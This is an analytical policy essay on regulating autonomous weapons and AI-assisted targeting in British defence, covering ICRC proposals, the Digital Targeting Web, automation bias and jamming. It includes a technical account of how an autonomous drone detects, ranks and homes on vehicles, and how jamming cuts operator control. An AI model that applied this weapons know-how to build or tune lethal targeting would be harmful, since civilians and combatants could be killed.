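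In *AI Weapons and the Danger of Losing Human Control*, Overton (2026) of Action on Armed Violence, a charity that monitors the harm from explosive weapons, expressed concern that AI used in targeting was becoming harder to understand. A month later, in *Killer Robots and the Failure to Regulate AI Warfare*, he criticised governments for failing to agree binding rules after 13 years of UN talks.

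### Two bans and a set of limits

Article 36 and the ICRC both focus on the "target profile", the stored description that a weapon compares with what its sensors detect, such as the shape, heat or radar signature of a type of vehicle. The profile may also match things that nobody meant to hit.

Both organisations would ban weapons whose effects the user cannot adequately predict. The ICRC reasons that a commander who does not choose the specific target must judge in advance whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as it is active. A commander cannot do that without being able to predict how the weapon will behave. The ICRC thinks the ban would probably cover weapons that keep learning after launch, and some swarms, because drones acting together can behave in ways nobody programmed.

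They would also ban weapons that target people. The ICRC's reasons are mostly practical. A soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may look much the same to a sensor as one about to shoulder it. Some states treat a white flag as surrender, others only as a request to talk. A civilian who steals weapons from a base is a lawful target if the theft is meant to help the enemy, but not if the thief wants to sell them. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which a machine could reliably make such distinctions.

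The ICRC would restrict all other autonomous weapons in five ways:

- They could attack only objects that are military "by nature", such as missiles, tanks, radars and warships.
- Users would have to limit how long they operate and over what area.
- Users would have to limit the number of strikes.
- Nobody could use them where civilians or civilian objects are present.
- A person would have to be able to supervise them and switch them off where feasible. Otherwise they would need a way to destroy or disable themselves.

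The "by nature" limit excludes objects that are military only because of how they are being used. An army may, for example, use a bus to move troops and return it to civilian use before the drone arrives. The ICRC is stricter than the campaigners on this point. In *Written Evidence (AIW0017)* (Minor, 2023), Article 36 asks for limits on time and area and a general duty of meaningful human control, but not for a rule that civilians must be absent.

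Applied to some familiar weapons, the ICRC's proposal would work roughly as follows.

| Weapon and use | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx gun firing at missiles in the open sea | Allowed | Missiles are military by nature, and the crew can stop the gun |
| Search drone hunting radars in an empty area | Allowed, within limits | It would need limits on time and area, and a way to disable itself |
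| Search drone hunting civilian lorries that an army has borrowed | Not allowed | The lorries are military only by use |
| Sentry gun that fires by itself at approaching people | Banned | It targets people |
| Swarm that changes its behaviour after launch | Probably banned | Its user may be unable to predict its effects |
| Project NYX drone that waits for approval of each target | Not covered | A person selects the target |

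Navies could therefore keep most of the autonomous weapons they already have. Britain could also use its new one-way drones to hunt tanks, but not near civilians. That would severely restrict their use in a European war fought in towns and villages.

In August 2026 the ICRC complained that the draft before the UN expert group lacked both the ban on targeting people and the "by nature" limit. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a sentence for each but endorses the draft as a sufficient basis for negotiations.

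### A standard that is hard to break

Campaigners' main complaint about British policy is that it sets no minimum level of human involvement, so the government cannot easily break it. They raised this complaint before the 2022 policy came out. In a letter that January, published by UNA-UK (2022), the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots objected that ministers had replaced a plain statement about fully autonomous weapons with a "highly caveated commitment" to context-appropriate human involvement. The campaign asked whether a person would always be in the loop when British forces used lethal force.

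When the policy appeared, Article 36 and other members of the campaign credited it with accepting that a limit exists, and that ethics as well as law should help determine where it lies. They also welcomed the end of the old definition, which they compared to science fiction. But they thought the new standard "could mean almost anything" and amounted to the military telling the public to "leave it to us". Drone Wars UK's *Killing By Code* calls the policy "vague to the point of meaninglessness".

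Drone Wars UK exaggerates, because the policy does rule out a weapon with no limits and no supervision. The list of factors Britain has since given the UN also includes time and the physical environment, two of the things Article 36 found missing, but Britain sets no limit on either.

Minor offers a fairer test, a list of questions that Article 36 first published in 2019. Would Britain accept a weapon that picks out people by their biometric features or apparent race, sex or age? Would it accept one whose target profile can change after launch without a person certifying the change? Would it let someone use a weapon without knowing what, besides the intended targets, might set it off? The 2022 policy does not answer these questions directly.

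The government usually argues against binding limits by saying that the right limit depends on the circumstances. That is true for some questions, such as how long a drone may search. But it is hard to think of any circumstances in which a weapon should select human targets by their apparent race, and ministers could ban that today without restricting any weapon they have announced.

### Existing law and the fear of outdated rules

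The government also replies that humanitarian law already sets the minimum. This does not answer the ICRC and Article 36, which accept that the law applies to autonomous weapons. The ICRC thinks a rigorous weapon review should already lead a state to impose many of the limits it proposes. But it argues that states disagree about what the law requires of these weapons, and that a treaty would settle the matter. Minor notes, for example, that the law does not specify how large an area or how long a period a single attack may cover, and that autonomous weapons can extend both.

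This is slightly awkward for the government. Britain would lose little by accepting the limits if existing law already imposes them, and if it does not, the law fails to provide the minimum that the campaigners want. Some of the ICRC's proposals clearly go further than existing law, and the government can reasonably ask why British forces should give up attacks that would be lawful today.

The ministry also worries that precise rules would soon be out of date. This is a serious problem for rules about a particular technique, such as neural networks, but much less of one for rules about time, place or the kind of target, which engineers cannot make obsolete. The ICRC points to a 1907 treaty that required certain sea mines to become harmless once the user had lost control of them. The same principle would make sense for drones. The ICRC and Minor (2024), in *Why the new UK government should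 support a treaty on autonomous weapons*, add that clear rules would help weapon makers, who could otherwise spend money on designs they later have to change.

Evasion is harder to prevent. A manufacturer might claim that its drone targets rifles and not the people carrying them. The ICRC has tried to anticipate this by extending its ban on targeting people to any profile that "otherwise represents" a person, but governments would argue about what "represents" means. The ban on unpredictable weapons is even more open to dispute. The ICRC wants users to be able to predict effects with "a reasonable degree of certainty", and a ministry could interpret "reasonable" as generously as Britain can now interpret "appropriate". Compliance with the ban on targeting people and the limit to military objects would be easier to check than compliance with this one.

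The history of landmines supports both sides. States agreed restrictions in 1980 and tightened them in 1996. Most states still thought the restrictions inadequate, and a ban on anti-personnel mines followed in 1997. The ban left anti-vehicle mines legal, just as the ICRC would still allow many autonomous weapons that attack equipment. The ICRC credits the ban with a vast fall in the number of victims. However, Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have since left the treaty because they fear Russia, so states may abandon even a precise and successful ban when they face a serious threat.

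The ICRC prefers the example of blinding lasers, which states banned in 1995 before any army had used them in battle. It may be too late to ban autonomous weapons that target people before they are used. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) recounts in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that a swarm of ten autonomous drones killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut, Ukraine, in 2024.

### Responsibility when nobody chose the target

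Minor argues that as weapons search larger areas for longer, their users make legal judgements based on "more and more diluted understandings" of where, when and against what they will use force. A witness in another Lords session called this "agency dilution". A commander may seem in control but may not be able to understand what effects the weapon will have.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz cites a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 as an example of the problem. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, and it flew with no link to them. It failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering. He asks who intended those deaths, since the operators "selected a target category, not a victim".

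This example is weaker than it first appears, because people chose to attack a petrol station, and a cruise missile can also hit a building on its way to a target. In the Bakhmut attack, the software picked the targets, but the drones' maker said of the area they attacked that "we just launch it and we know everything will be dead". Whoever launched them presumably meant to kill the soldiers there, so this is not a clear case of missing responsibility either. Responsibility is hardest to assign when a commander sends a drone after tanks in good faith and it hits a school bus.

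The UK Government insists that accountability stays with people, which answers the claim that nobody would be legally responsible. A state is responsible for an unlawful attack by its forces even if no individual has committed a crime.

But it does not show that a court could hold the right person to account. Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that international criminal law requires intent, so a commander is unlikely to be prosecuted if a drone kills unforeseeably while out of contact. If an enemy has jammed the drone, investigators may never find out what it detected. Enemark adds that blame must be fair. Someone who could neither understand the software nor intervene would be a "predesignated scapegoat", and the real cause of the mistake would remain.

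Binding limits would solve part of this problem. If a treaty prohibited using search drones near civilians, an investigator could establish a violation by showing that a commander had launched one over an inhabited town, without proving that the commander meant to hit the bus. Burt would make it a war crime to use a weapon that is not under human control. Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants the companies that build these weapons to be liable too.

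### People as sensor data

The campaigners would object to machines that target people even if the machines rarely made mistakes. Minor calls it "digital dehumanisation", in which the weapon treats a person as an object that matches a profile and no human considers whether to kill that person. The ICRC (2022) has a similar ethical concern about replacing human decisions on life and death with sensors and software. A witness told the Lords, in evidence published by UK Parliament, that this threat to dignity also raises concerns under the Martens clause, which protects people under the "principles of humanity" where no specific rule applies. Enemark writes that soldiers have sometimes spared enemies they could lawfully have killed, and that some opponents of autonomous weapons argue software is incapable of such mercy.

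An obvious objection to the dignity argument is that artillery is impersonal too. The gunners may never see the people their shells kill, and nobody considers each victim. Supporters can answer that an autonomous weapon, unlike a shell, sorts people into those who should live and those who should die by applying a description of whom to attack.

The strength of this argument depends on how the weapon's target profile describes people. Minor warns that profiles could include signs of race or gender. At an event reported by UNA-UK, Andy Bailey of the UK campaign raised similar fears about facial recognition and systems that give individuals a "strike score". A weapon that treated every young man in a district as a fighter would wrong all of them, including those it did not hit. The argument is less persuasive for a uniformed soldier in a trench, because the law already allows him to be targeted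 for the group he belongs to.

The case for binding limits is more persuasive outside war. Human Rights Watch expects police forces as well as armies to use autonomous weapons, and the ICRC thinks autonomous weapons that target people would probably be incompatible with human rights law, under which force must be a last resort.

### Whether autonomous weapons could spare civilians

Supporters of these weapons often answer all such objections by claiming that machines could kill fewer civilians. Enemark, who is not a supporter, finds this claim intuitively appealing. Soldiers have a poor record of telling fighters from civilians, and fear and anger drive many atrocities. A machine feels neither, and if it did better than soldiers, states would seem to have a duty to use it.

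This only partly answers the argument about dignity, because the campaigners object to how people would be killed as well as to how many. But most civilians would presumably prefer a smaller chance of dying to a more dignified death, and if autonomous weapons clearly saved many lives, it would be hard to ban them on grounds of dignity alone.

Nobody has shown that autonomous weapons would behave better than human soldiers. Enemark doubts the comparison itself because it takes human failings as the standard, so if soldiers behaved worse in future, people could excuse worse machines. He adds that cleaner strikes might not reduce overall suffering if faster attacks and counterattacks made wars escalate. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) similarly warns that wars could become more frequent even if each one killed fewer civilians. Enemark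 admits that such predictions are hard to substantiate, whichever side makes them.

The campaigners' evidence is not conclusive either. Drone Wars UK claims that faster targeting will "inevitably" kill more civilians. Burt cites disasters involving air defences, including Iran Air Flight 655, which an American warship shot down in 1988, and two Patriot missile attacks on friendly aircraft in 2003. He blames speed, complexity and the demands on operators who have become passive supervisors. But the US Navy's inquiry into the 1988 disaster found that crew members reported the airliner was descending when the ship's computer correctly showed it climbing.

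The claim about saving civilians is also a weak objection to much of the two-part proposal. Nobody can show that a weapon would spare civilians without predicting what it will hit, so the claim does not justify unpredictable weapons. And the proposal already allows autonomous weapons to attack missiles and tanks away from civilians.

The claim is more relevant to the ICRC's rule that civilians must be absent. Suppose an enemy rocket launcher is parked in a village street. A remotely piloted drone could destroy it while a person watched for civilians, and the ICRC argues that the existing duty of precaution may require a commander to choose such a weapon where feasible. If jamming ruled out the piloted drone, the commander might have to choose between a search drone that hits only the launcher and artillery that destroys half the street. The ICRC's rule would forbid the search drone, while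 existing law might still permit the artillery.

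## Whether AI-assisted targeting leaves the decision with a person

The limits that the ICRC and Article 36 want would apply to weapons that choose their own targets, but not to a strike in which software found a rocket launcher in a village, an officer approved the attack and a gun crew fired the shells. Britain is building the Digital Targeting Web, a network for attacks of this kind. The government describes it as support for human decisions, but some of its officials have told companies they want people involved only "by exception".

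### How the web would work

The Strategic Defence Review bases the web on three elements. Sensors, such as radars and drones, detect a possible threat. Deciders work out what it is and how to respond. "Effectors" then act on the decision, for instance by firing a missile or jamming a radio. POST explains that the web will be a series of connected systems rather than a single one. It will run on the Digital Backbone, a separate programme to give the forces common networks, cloud computing and access to AI.

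The forces want these connections because their data is held in many separate places. In the Ministry of Defence's *The Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026), a guide for companies that might supply the technology, officials complain that information is scattered across systems, networks and locations, with different rules on who may see it. One service's drone may spot something that another service's guns could hit, but the gunners may not find out in time.

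POST gives the example of a warship that detects several enemy drones flying towards a British base on an island. The ship destroys some, but others get past. The ship automatically sends its data to a nearby headquarters, where human "deciders" confirm the threat and order an RAF jet to shoot down the rest. Troops at the base receive the same information and prepare their air defences.

A person clearly orders that attack. POST's tank example ends with the system matching the tank to the best nearby weapon, before anyone orders that weapon to fire. POST probably assumes a person gives the order, since it describes the web as a decision support system for human operators.

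Officials want to automate much of what happens before the decision. The table shows how the Challenge Book's requirements and scenarios divide the work.

| Step | What the software would do | What people would do |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting | Gather data from satellites, drones, allies and public sources, and merge it | Work from the merged picture |
| Identifying | Find targets automatically and present them | Look at the targets it presents |
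| Ranking | Put targets in order of risk and importance to the mission | Receive recommendations |
| Deciding | Match targets to weapons and help to plan an attack | Check the recommendations and authorise action |
| Watching | Send drones to keep targets under surveillance | Not specified |

The people who approve strikes can judge only the information that reaches them. In one of the Ministry of Defence's scenarios, the system filters "the noise" out of a naval group's sensor data before staff see it. In another, a surge of data arrives over a poor connection, and the system sends the items about imminent threats first. Some filtering is unavoidable, because nobody could watch every feed. But if the software leaves out the image that shows a school bus among the lorries, the officer who approves the strike will not know the image exists.

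### The deadlines and Project ASGARD

The government announced £1bn for the web in 2025, with a first version due in 2026 and delivery in 2027. Ministers have been vaguer about what they will deliver. According to Parallel Parliament's *Military Intelligence* (2026), Luke Pollard told MPs in January 2026 that the first elements would consist of "the digitisation of selected targeting processes". He would not give a date for the full web, saying it would need constant evolution. Parallel Parliament also records him saying later that month that plans for a wider web by 2027 were progressing, and that the ministry was setting up a Defence Targeting Enterprise Office to coordinate the work.

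RUSI's *Making Sense of Britain's Digital Targeting Web* points out that the web is neither a project nor a programme, so it has no end state. Officials told companies that they simply wanted to increase the "scale, pace and precision" of targeting by 2030. Because there is no end state, ministers can meet the 2027 deadline easily by presenting any useful improvement as the web. The effect on human decisions is also hard to examine, because there is no final design to compare with the policy.

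Work on the Digital Targeting Web seems to be at an early stage. An event notice from the trade association techUK, *Introducing the Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book*, describes the first test case as improving how Britain works within NATO's targeting system. The team was still looking for help to explore solutions. In a written answer on 17 July 2026, the government was still describing what the web "will connect" (UK Parliament, 2026). POST adds that the Digital Backbone, on which the web depends, is behind schedule.

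The Army has got further with Project ASGARD, which is meant to help soldiers find and attack targets from much greater distances. It tried out a prototype in Estonia in 2025 and plans to keep upgrading the system beyond 2026. The Navy's Maritime Fighting Web will link its crewed and uncrewed ships, and the RAF's NEXUS passes information directly between aircraft and ground units.

The Army is also paying for software to help with the decision itself. Drone Wars UK reports that 26 companies have won contracts under a framework for AI that supports Army targeting, and that the tender notice of July 2025 focused on the "Decide" element of the process. Chris Cole, the group's director, told Computer Weekly that speeding up these decisions "significantly erodes human oversight and accountability". He is right if the Army saves time by shortening the officer's review, but sending coordinates automatically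 instead of reading them out over a radio would leave the review intact and might give the officer more time to think.

Ministers have not said which they intend. The targeting cycle includes the human decision, and in June 2025 the government told Parliament that automating processes would speed up the cycle "end-to-end", according to Parallel Parliament's *Military Intelligence*.

### "Human by exception"

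The ministry's Defence Targeting Enterprise presented slides to companies at an industry day for the web in March 2026. Tollast and colleagues cite the slides in their August 2026 RUSI paper and quote one of the strategic principles as "automation by default, human by exception".

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a non-profit newsroom in London, has quoted the phrase as "autonomous by default". That would be a stronger statement, because "autonomous" suggests that the machine makes choices, while an automated process may only follow fixed steps. RUSI's wording is probably right, because it closely resembles "Assume automation; prove trust", a principle in the Challenge Book, which officials published in the same month.

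Even in RUSI's version, the principle could mean two different things. Officials may want software to automate routine work, such as merging data and checking which drones are free, while people make the serious decisions, including every decision to strike. Or they may want software to process most targets from start to finish and refer only the doubtful ones to people, in which case nobody would approve most of the strikes.

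Britain's policy does not clearly rule out the second arrangement, because limits set in advance may count as appropriate human involvement. But it would be very hard to describe such a system as decision support for human operators, as POST does.

The Challenge Book is more reassuring than the slides. Its principle of assuming automation calls for "machine-speed operations", but also for systems that can explain their outputs and for records that nobody can alter afterwards. However, its most direct requirement on human involvement is unfortunately worded. It requires humans to remain in the loop, "augmenting decision making rather than taking the decisions", which taken literally means that people only assist while software makes the decisions.

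The drafters may well have meant the reverse. In the scenario below the requirement, AI ranks the targets and makes recommendations, and human operators "validate AI outputs" to ensure they follow the rules of engagement, the orders on when troops may use force. In another scenario, human decision-makers authorise the course of action. But companies will design products from this document and could read its central line on human involvement either way. The Ministry of Defence published it on 20 March and plans a new version every quarter, so the line would be easy to correct.

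The principle that legal and ethical checks "must accelerate tempo, not constrain it" comes from the same slides and also covers security and technical assurance, the testing that gives people grounds to trust a system. The Challenge Book suggests that officials hope to achieve this through "policy-as-code", which means writing rules into software so that it applies them automatically. For example, British forces already keep a list of places they must not strike, and software could instantly check every proposed target against that list.

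Software checks would work well for rules with a definite answer, such as whether a building is on a particular list or whether an officer is senior enough to approve a certain kind of strike. They are much less suited to deciding whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive, since someone has to weigh that harm against the military advantage. A programmer could set a maximum number of expected civilian deaths, but a strike below the maximum might still be excessive if the target mattered little. An officer who sees that every check has passed may not notice that none of them assessed whether the harm would be excessive.

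Officials also want to use automation in assurance. In one scenario, software continuously reviews updates to the web, so that the people responsible for its safety and legality can quickly see the effects of each change without "long and process driven assurance". This might catch faults sooner than a yearly inspection. But it would rely on one piece of software to check another, and both might miss the same problems.

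Tollast and colleagues also quote a goal from the slides in the form "XX targets in XX time". They warn that counting targets may make forces more lethal while pushing aside the human judgement needed to win a war. Such a goal could also lead officers to review recommendations less carefully, because spending time on a doubtful case would put their unit behind schedule.

### Three thousand targets a day

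Tollast and colleagues mention an unnamed European general who wants to identify 3,000 targets a day. This is not a British requirement, but armies already work on a similar scale. POST cites a Ukrainian government figure of up to 2,000 successful strikes a day in 2025 with the help of DELTA, Ukraine's digital battlefield system.

Suppose that a headquarters shared 3,000 targets among 20 officers, each working 12 hours without a break. Each officer would judge 150 targets in a shift, with 4.8 minutes for each. If the software were wrong about 1% of them, an officer would see one or two mistakes in an average shift, among nearly 150 correct recommendations, and would need to stay alert enough to spot them.

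Nearly five minutes may be plenty for a radar in an empty field, but it is probably too little for a house where a family may be living. It is still 14 times the 20 seconds that Israeli officers reportedly spent on each target from the Lavender system. At 20 seconds each, two officers could get through all 3,000 targets in one shift, so the number of staff matters as much as the software. Tollast and colleagues note that digital targeting systems need fewer people because they automate many tasks. If the ministry used the web to cut posts, it could lose the extra thinking time that automation had created.

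Now suppose that people saw only the exceptions, which were 5% of the total. The officers would have 150 targets between them and could spend 96 minutes of working time on each. No one would see the other 2,850. At the same error rate, about 28 of those would be mistakes, assuming mistakes were equally common in both groups.

Good software would do better than that, because it would send people the cases most likely to be wrong. If it passed on 20 of its 30 mistakes and the officers, with an hour and a half for each case, caught all 20, ten mistakes would remain. Officers who spent 4.8 minutes on every target would have to catch two-thirds of the mistakes to do as well, which would be difficult at the end of a 12-hour shift. Having people review only the cases the software sends them could therefore be safer than asking them to approve every target.

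That result depends on the software detecting when it is likely to be wrong. If it made a mistake with high confidence, as ARI warns it can, the mistake would not count as an exception, so no officer would see it. An enemy who learned what the software identified with the highest confidence could also arrange decoys, or even real civilians, to match it.

These 28 mistakes would not all lead to civilian deaths. The general wants to identify 3,000 targets, not necessarily to strike them, and some of the mistakes would be burnt-out tanks or wooden decoys. The 1% error rate is also an assumption. But the calculation suggests two figures the ministry could measure and publish: how many targets it expects one person to judge in a shift, and what share of all targets nobody will see. Neither figure would help an enemy much.

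### What it takes to check a target

An officer with enough time may still lack the means to check a recommendation. Tollast and colleagues examine this problem by imagining a war in which a British brigade faces a much larger Russian army. The Russian headquarters and their reserve sites alone would add at least 40 to 45 potential targets. Ground radars might detect scores or even hundreds more vehicles and people on foot.

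Radio signals would reveal many of these positions, but they give a less accurate location at long range and do not show who else is nearby. Staff would need a drone, aircraft or satellite to look at each target before they could safely attack, unless the area was remote and empty. The officer in the example above might have 96 minutes to spare and still have to decide without a picture because all the drones were in use elsewhere.

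The right answer may also be something other than a strike. If an enemy headquarters is close to civilians, the forces could jam its communications instead of bombing it. A mobile phone mast may help to guide enemy drones while serving friendly troops and local people. Tollast and colleagues expect that people will have to make many of these decisions in several stages, rather than simply choosing whether to fire, and that this will limit how much targeting can speed up. Software that presents one target with one recommended weapon makes it easy to forget the other options. The ministry wants to avoid this, at least in some cases, since one scenario in the Challenge Book has software compare violent and non-violent ways to achieve the same effect.

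The researchers also describe how the web could remove the human decision. A satellite detects a target, a drone flies over to investigate, and the drone instantly sends the coordinates to an artillery unit. In their view, this chain would have no human involvement. The gunners would presumably still be human, but a set of coordinates would give them little basis for refusing to fire. Neither the drone nor the gun would need to be an autonomous weapon by itself, because someone could create such a chain by setting the network to forward coordinates without waiting for approval.

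For allied operations, the Challenge Book requires British targeting data to go "direct to allied effector based on prioritisation". The requirement does not specify whether a British or an allied officer would approve the attack, and each might assume that the other had checked for civilians. Tollast and colleagues raise a related risk, that one country's system could mark an attack on a site as too dangerous to civilians while an ally's unconnected system lists the site as a legitimate target.

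Officials do not agree about how much the web will change targeting. A senior policymaker told the researchers that modern targeting policy is "nothing fundamentally different" from that of recent decades. Practitioners often had no shared understanding of how their jobs would change or how much the ministry would automate. The researchers conclude that it is too early to be sure existing policy is sufficient, because nobody has set out what the finished process will look like.

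That conclusion seems right and is hard to dismiss as hostility to the technology. Four companies that sell defence technology, Fujitsu, Leonardo, Systematic and Thales, helped fund the research, although RUSI says it kept its independence. The researchers also accept that software could make targeting more accurate by examining far more data about each target, and could improve estimates of civilian harm. But they argue that these benefits need strong safeguards, which are the part of the process that people in a hurry are most tempted to cut.

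They also identify a political problem. If junior commanders approve most strikes, ministers will have to answer for decisions they knew nothing about. One ministry official told them that the damage now appears instantly on social media, "leading to demands of accountability from ministers". Ministers may respond by tolerating less risk just as commanders need more freedom. Ministers could resolve some of this by setting more precise limits in advance, which would also give officers a clearer basis for rejecting the software's recommendations.

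### How readily people accept bad advice

Approving a recommendation is a real decision only if the person might reject it. Holbrook and colleagues tested whether people would do so in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), with two experiments on more than 500 volunteers acting as drone operators. The volunteers saw a quick series of pictures, each marked with a symbol as an enemy or a civilian. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which it was and decide whether to fire a missile. They could change their minds after a robot gave its assessment.

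The robot's advice was random, but the volunteers did not know that. They usually reversed their decision when the advice contradicted it. Their accuracy fell from about 70% on their first answers to about 50% on their final ones, which is no better than chance.

The experiment shows that people who are unsure may defer to a machine that gives random advice, even when they believe that lives depend on the answer. It does not predict how often British officers would make the same mistake. The volunteers had no military training, saw each picture for less than a second and could not ask for a second look. A targeting system should also be far better than random, so following its advice would often be sensible. But an officer who sees only the exceptions would be unsure much of the time, since those are the hard cases. It would help if the software clearly showed how uncertain each recommendation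 was.

Training might reduce the problem, but a little could make it worse. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. The people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were more likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. The participants were members of the public, but if officers behave the same way, a short introductory course could increase their trust in AI without improving their judgement.

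This finding is relevant to the ministry's training plans. In the Challenge Book, officials ask how technology could "reduce the training burden", and they want occasional users of the web to adapt quickly to changes in it. This would help in a war, when the forces may have to call up reservists at short notice. It could also produce many users who know only a little about the system and trust it too readily.

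People can also make the opposite mistake and disregard correct information from a machine, as the American crew did before they shot down an airliner in 1988. A rule that encouraged officers to overrule the software more often could therefore lead to deaths too. Officers' ability to tell its good recommendations from its bad ones matters more than how often they overrule it.

The ministry could measure this before the web enters service. It already wants training that closely imitates the live system and simulations to test new weapons and procedures within the web. During an exercise, it could plant a known number of false targets among the real ones, vary how long officers have to check each target, and count how many of the false ones they catch. It would learn more about its officers this way than from experiments with volunteers.

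### The school in Minab

The strikes on the school in Minab, Iran, which reports blamed on human error, showed what can happen when people approve targets at great speed. Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* quotes a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in the inquiry said that staff had finished in days what used to take weeks or months. The staff were matching sites from an existing library of possible targets, and had to reassess and approve more than a thousand of them.

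The American forces manage their targeting with Maven, a system made by the software company Palantir. Palantir has repeatedly said that its software does not make lethal decisions and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets. This may be entirely true and still be consistent with what the officials described, because people can approve every target without having enough time to find out that one is a school.

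Drone Wars UK suspects that supporters of AI in the Pentagon wanted to show how quickly the forces could produce targets. That is plausible, but the officials' account, as Bloomberg reports it, establishes only that the work was rushed. It does not show that software recommended the school, or that staff working by hand would have noticed the mistake, since armies also bombed the wrong buildings before they had AI. For Britain, the inquiry's account is strong evidence that human approval is not enough by itself, but weaker evidence about the danger of any particular software.

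RUSI reports that early work on the British targeting web focused on deliberate targeting, in which staff prepare targets days or weeks ahead. This produces a store of targets that can become out of date. A barracks may close and a clinic may open in its place. Software can retrieve the old entry, but it cannot detect the building's new use unless someone or something has looked at it since. The web could display the date of the last check beside every target and block approval if the check was too old. That would slow some strikes, but it would be a good use of the time saved elsewhere.

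Some of the American circumstances may not apply to Britain. The Pentagon's leaders had publicly put "maximum lethality" ahead of legal caution, and British ministers speak very differently. But Tollast and colleagues think the Ministry of Defence should still be concerned, because it has recently drawn attention to weaknesses in how it prevents and responds to civilian harm. They add that software tools for protecting civilians already exist and could be part of a targeting system, though it is unclear when or whether armies use them.

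The pace at Minab was also slower than some European commanders want. Staff who reassess a thousand targets over several days handle a few hundred a day, while the unnamed general wants to identify 3,000. Boardman and McNeish's draft requirements would make each project team state how much time a person needs to understand a situation and decide. In the Challenge Book, the ministry asks suppliers to reduce the total time targeting takes but sets no minimum time for the human check.

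## Whether control set before launch is enough for expendable weapons

Once jamming has cut a drone's radio link, nobody can check its strike, so the last human decision may come an hour or more before the explosion. British policy allows people to control a weapon by setting its limits in advance, and that may be the only control over some of the one-way drones Britain is buying.

### How jamming removes the person

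A jammer broadcasts radio noise on the frequencies that a drone uses. Noise on the control link stops the operator from seeing the drone's video or sending it orders, and noise on the satellite navigation signal stops the drone from determining its position. Fortune (2025) reports that Russian jamming makes drones veer off course or fall from the sky, and that many American models have not withstood it.

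Jamming does not always force an army to let software choose the target. An operator can pick a vehicle on the video feed and let the software follow it for the last part of the flight. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from a Washington think tank, puts the range of this lock-on at up to 2 km. At 20 metres a second, a drone covers that distance in 100 seconds, so even if the link fails after lock-on, a person has chosen the vehicle less than two minutes before the strike. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, describes lock-on as the only large-scale use of machine vision in the war so far. Some drones in Ukraine also trail an optical fibre, which is immune to jamming but limits their range.

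Neither method is much help if the jamming covers the last 50 km, or if nobody knows exactly where the target is. In those cases, planners have to decide before launch what the drone will do when it loses contact. It could turn back, ditch somewhere empty, attack only a target someone has already approved, or go on searching and attack whatever matches its instructions.

If the drone gives up when it loses its link, the enemy can protect a whole area by switching on a jammer. If it keeps searching, the same jammer turns a drone that needed human approval into one that does not. Samuel Bendett, an adviser at the Centre for Naval Analyses, an American research organisation, described the second problem in Defense News' *European drone builders tinker with AI in navigation and targeting* (2025). Without a link, a strike can be based only on data already on the drone, and battlefield conditions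 can change quickly.

### How the drone finds a target

*From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), by the Swedish company Scaleout, describes one such system. The drone carries a camera and a small commercial computer, an Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano. The software examines about 30 images a second, draws a box around anything that resembles a vehicle it has learned to recognise, and adds a label and a confidence score. In Scaleout's trial the targets were a missile launcher, a command vehicle and a radar vehicle.

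Next, the software works out where the vehicle is. It stores the real size of each vehicle type, so it can calculate the distance from how large the vehicle looks in the image. A launcher that appears half as wide is twice as far away. Single estimates were wrong by up to 5%, but averaging many brought the error down to one or two metres.

If the drone detects several vehicles, a formula ranks them by criteria people set for the mission. If the top-ranked vehicle disappears behind trees, the drone flies to its last known position and looks again. Once it detects the vehicle with enough confidence, it steers towards it and corrects its course 30 to 50 times a second. Scaleout does not describe any step that checks for civilians beside the target or for a crew trying to surrender.

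The company's software also directed a real strike on a Swedish test range in January 2026. Amir (2026) reported in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that the drone relied on a map drawn by people. It detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it, according to InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Amir's article. People had defined and started the mission, and a pilot with a working link stood by throughout but did not intervene.

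"NATO-backed" here means that NATO's accelerator for start-ups, DIANA, selected Scaleout in 2025, as Defence Blog's *Sweden and France make AI that learns itself in combat* explains. It does not mean that the alliance has adopted the weapon. The test showed that a small drone can find, rank and attack a target by itself. But the pilot could have stopped it, so the test did not cover the situation in which such a drone would be needed, when a pilot cannot intervene.

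Scaleout's own account may describe a different flight, since it names another airframe. Scaleout acknowledges that heavy fog "challenged" the detection software. It reports the accuracy of the drone's position estimates but not how often the software misidentified objects, which matters far more for the safety of people nearby.

### The limits a commander can set

A commander who cannot supervise the drone can still restrict it before launch. The table gives some possible settings for a drone that hunts tanks.

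| Limit | Possible setting | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Target type | Tanks only | The software mistakes a digger for a tank, or the tank's crew has given up |
| Area | A box 2 km by 2 km | Civilians enter the box after launch |
| Time | 20 minutes of searching | The situation changes within 20 minutes |
| Altitude | Above the rooftops until the final dive | The blast reaches people near the target |
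| Number of strikes | One for each drone | Several drones attack the same wrong vehicle |
| Lost link | Stop searching and ditch in a chosen field | Someone is in the field |

Engineers can make some of these limits fairly robust. Saab's *BlueBear successfully demonstrates autonomous containment technology for the RAF* describes a system that keeps a drone inside a set area even after a technical malfunction. BlueBear, which Saab owns, spent 18 months developing it with a consultancy and flew it on two types of drone. The system also keeps the drones in a swarm from colliding, but it cannot keep civilians out of the area.

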